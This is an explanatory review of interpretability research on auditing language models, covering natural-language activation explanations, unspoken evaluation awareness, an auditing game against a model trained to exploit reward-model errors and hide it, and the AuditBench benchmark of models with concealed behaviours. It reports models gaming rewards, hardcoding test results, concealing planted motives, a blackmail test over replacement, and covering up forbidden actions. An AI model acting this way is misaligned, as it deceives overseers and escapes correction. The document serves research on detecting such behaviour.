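The best-corroborated finding concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA explanations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five transcripts, each involving a different language, and the explanations referred to the right language well before the model wrote in it. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language,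 and they later found such examples.

Another case shows how searching the explanations for "deception" could mislead an auditor. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. They checked this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly SAE features affect an answer. The model had worked out an answer before using the tool, and a feature for "ends in 91" from that answer outweighed one for "ends in 92". The labelled features therefore supported an explanation that came from another method.

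The researchers also tested an explanation by editing it. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, rebuilt the activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. But the original behaviour was brittle and apparently did not recur on the public version of the model.

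NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

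Researchers can spot these errors by comparing the explanation with the text. They have no comparable record for checking a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, so the error rate for those claims is unknown.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion

In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It did not, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

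To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. They then checked whether the measure changed as expected in three comparisons:

- It was higher on evaluations than on real traffic.
- In six evaluations, it rose when they steered towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered away from it.
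- Across eleven evaluations, it fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic, although several of the differences were within the noise.

These results support the claim that NLAs detect evaluation awareness, but the researchers stress that the measure isn't calibrated. If it flags 20% of transcripts, that doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. But with 50 transcripts, the true noise floor could be as high as about 14%, so a rate slightly above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

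The measure also missed awareness that the model had put into words. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the responses did. The 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion, and even tokens next to that passage had explanations that didn't mention the suspicion.

### An auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive to exploit known errors in the reward models that score answers during training. The model had been trained on invented documents about 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. To succeed, the agent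 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models, not just that it put chocolate in odd recipes.

Even with NLAs, the agent succeeded in only 12–15% of its attempts, compared with under 3% without them. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, got a reply that included chocolate, and found NLA explanations that linked this to known reward-model biases. The NLA's training data didn't include the invented documents, but the NLA had started as a copy of the model trained on them.

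SAEs didn't reliably help under any conditions. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. NLAs didn't always help either. When the agent could search only the early training data, it found the invented documents almost immediately, and NLAs were close to a distraction.

The grading may have favoured NLAs. The researchers extended an earlier scoring rule to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the rule undervalued it. They tuned the new rule to match their own verdicts on 22 reports, then finalised it before grading all the runs. The change is reasonable if the evidence is sound, but it means the game doesn't fully test whether an auditor should trust an NLA explanation.

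### The AuditBench results

Internal tools look less useful on a broader benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Most of the models had learned not to admit their behaviour. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

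With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The effect of adding an internal tool depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations. To stop the models confessing, they either trained them to imitate evasive answers or used a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The table averages results across five internal tools, including SAEs and steering.

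| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Change from internal tools (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Imitation | Within 1 of zero |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 |

Internal tools therefore helped only with the easiest models. SAEs gave little benefit on any type overall, although they helped in individual cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 of 16 with SAE features about AI governance, and in 15 of 16 when a second language model generated varied openings for the target's replies. Across all the models, the best tool used a second model to generate passages for the target to continue, and reached 58.0%.

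Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Other tools produced false leads. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

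### Why the results differ

SAEs rarely helped in either study. The studies differ mainly on internal tools in general, and AuditBench didn't test NLAs. The closest tool it included, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation in words and was one of the two strongest internal tools. An agent may find a sentence about reward-model biases easier to use than a list of features, because the agent doesn't have to work out what connects the features.

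The target models also differed. The Haiku model had learned about its motive from documents, and in AuditBench internal tools helped most with models trained that way. Chat alone almost never revealed the motive, whereas some AuditBench behaviours were obvious in ordinary replies, so there was more room for improvement with the Haiku model. Sonnet 4.6 may also have made better use of its tools than Haiku 4.5 did. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

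*Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the concern about both studies that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Narrow training can leave unusually clear traces. Shone and Dunlap exploit such traces by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The method requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have.

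### How internal evidence enters release decisions

Anthropic's public risk documents use evidence from a model's internals in a supporting role. One of them, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, separates the risk that the model attempts something harmful from the risk that the attempt succeeds. Evidence on the first risk comes from an alignment audit, early use within the company, checks on training, experience with earlier models and tests of how well the model can hide what it does. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low, but higher than for its previous models.

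Anthropic argues that if those earlier models had concealed bad goals, they would probably have made detectable mistakes. It says it is "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box" investigation it has done. Because this reassurance comes from not finding a problem, its value depends on how often the same methods would have found a real one. The wording suggests that Anthropic gave it little weight.

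Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight claims, one of which is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It supports this claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, the training process and the alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the argument from the alignment assessment. Internal evidence could help detect evaluation awareness, which may not show in a model's written answers.

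Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved further towards such uses. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the team had mainly pursued a complete account of how models work, but now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

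Models have caused real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. This is a causal question about a single case, and a feature's label alone isn't enough to answer it.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

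Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call on researchers to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and to measure progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested now and stand in for the real aim. For example, finding a planted behaviour stands in for finding one that nobody planted. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change, Nanda (2025) uses the Claude Sonnet work on evaluation awareness as an example, because simple steering worked better there than more complex methods.

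This approach has a clear advantage for audits because researchers can count how often an auditor finds a hidden behaviour with and without a feature, even if they never agree on whether the feature really represents deception. Both auditing studies compared these rates, and the comparison exposed a weakness in SAEs that good label scores would not have revealed.

The main objection is that a proxy task can stop measuring what it was meant to measure, especially once researchers optimise for it. This has already happened on a small scale. The NLA runs that produced garbled text were still improving on their training measure. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools with quick tests of whether the output contained relevant clues, but tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent.

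Success in auditing a planted behaviour is a proxy for success in auditing one that nobody planted. On AuditBench's document-trained models with the milder training against confession, the tool that generated passages for the model to continue succeeded in 86.6% of runs. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a developer who tested only the first group might wrongly think the problem was nearly solved.

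According to Henry, Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, but thinks that helping with the systems that come before it would justify the investment. For those systems, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each auditing tool on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of these models most resembles the next one an auditor examines.
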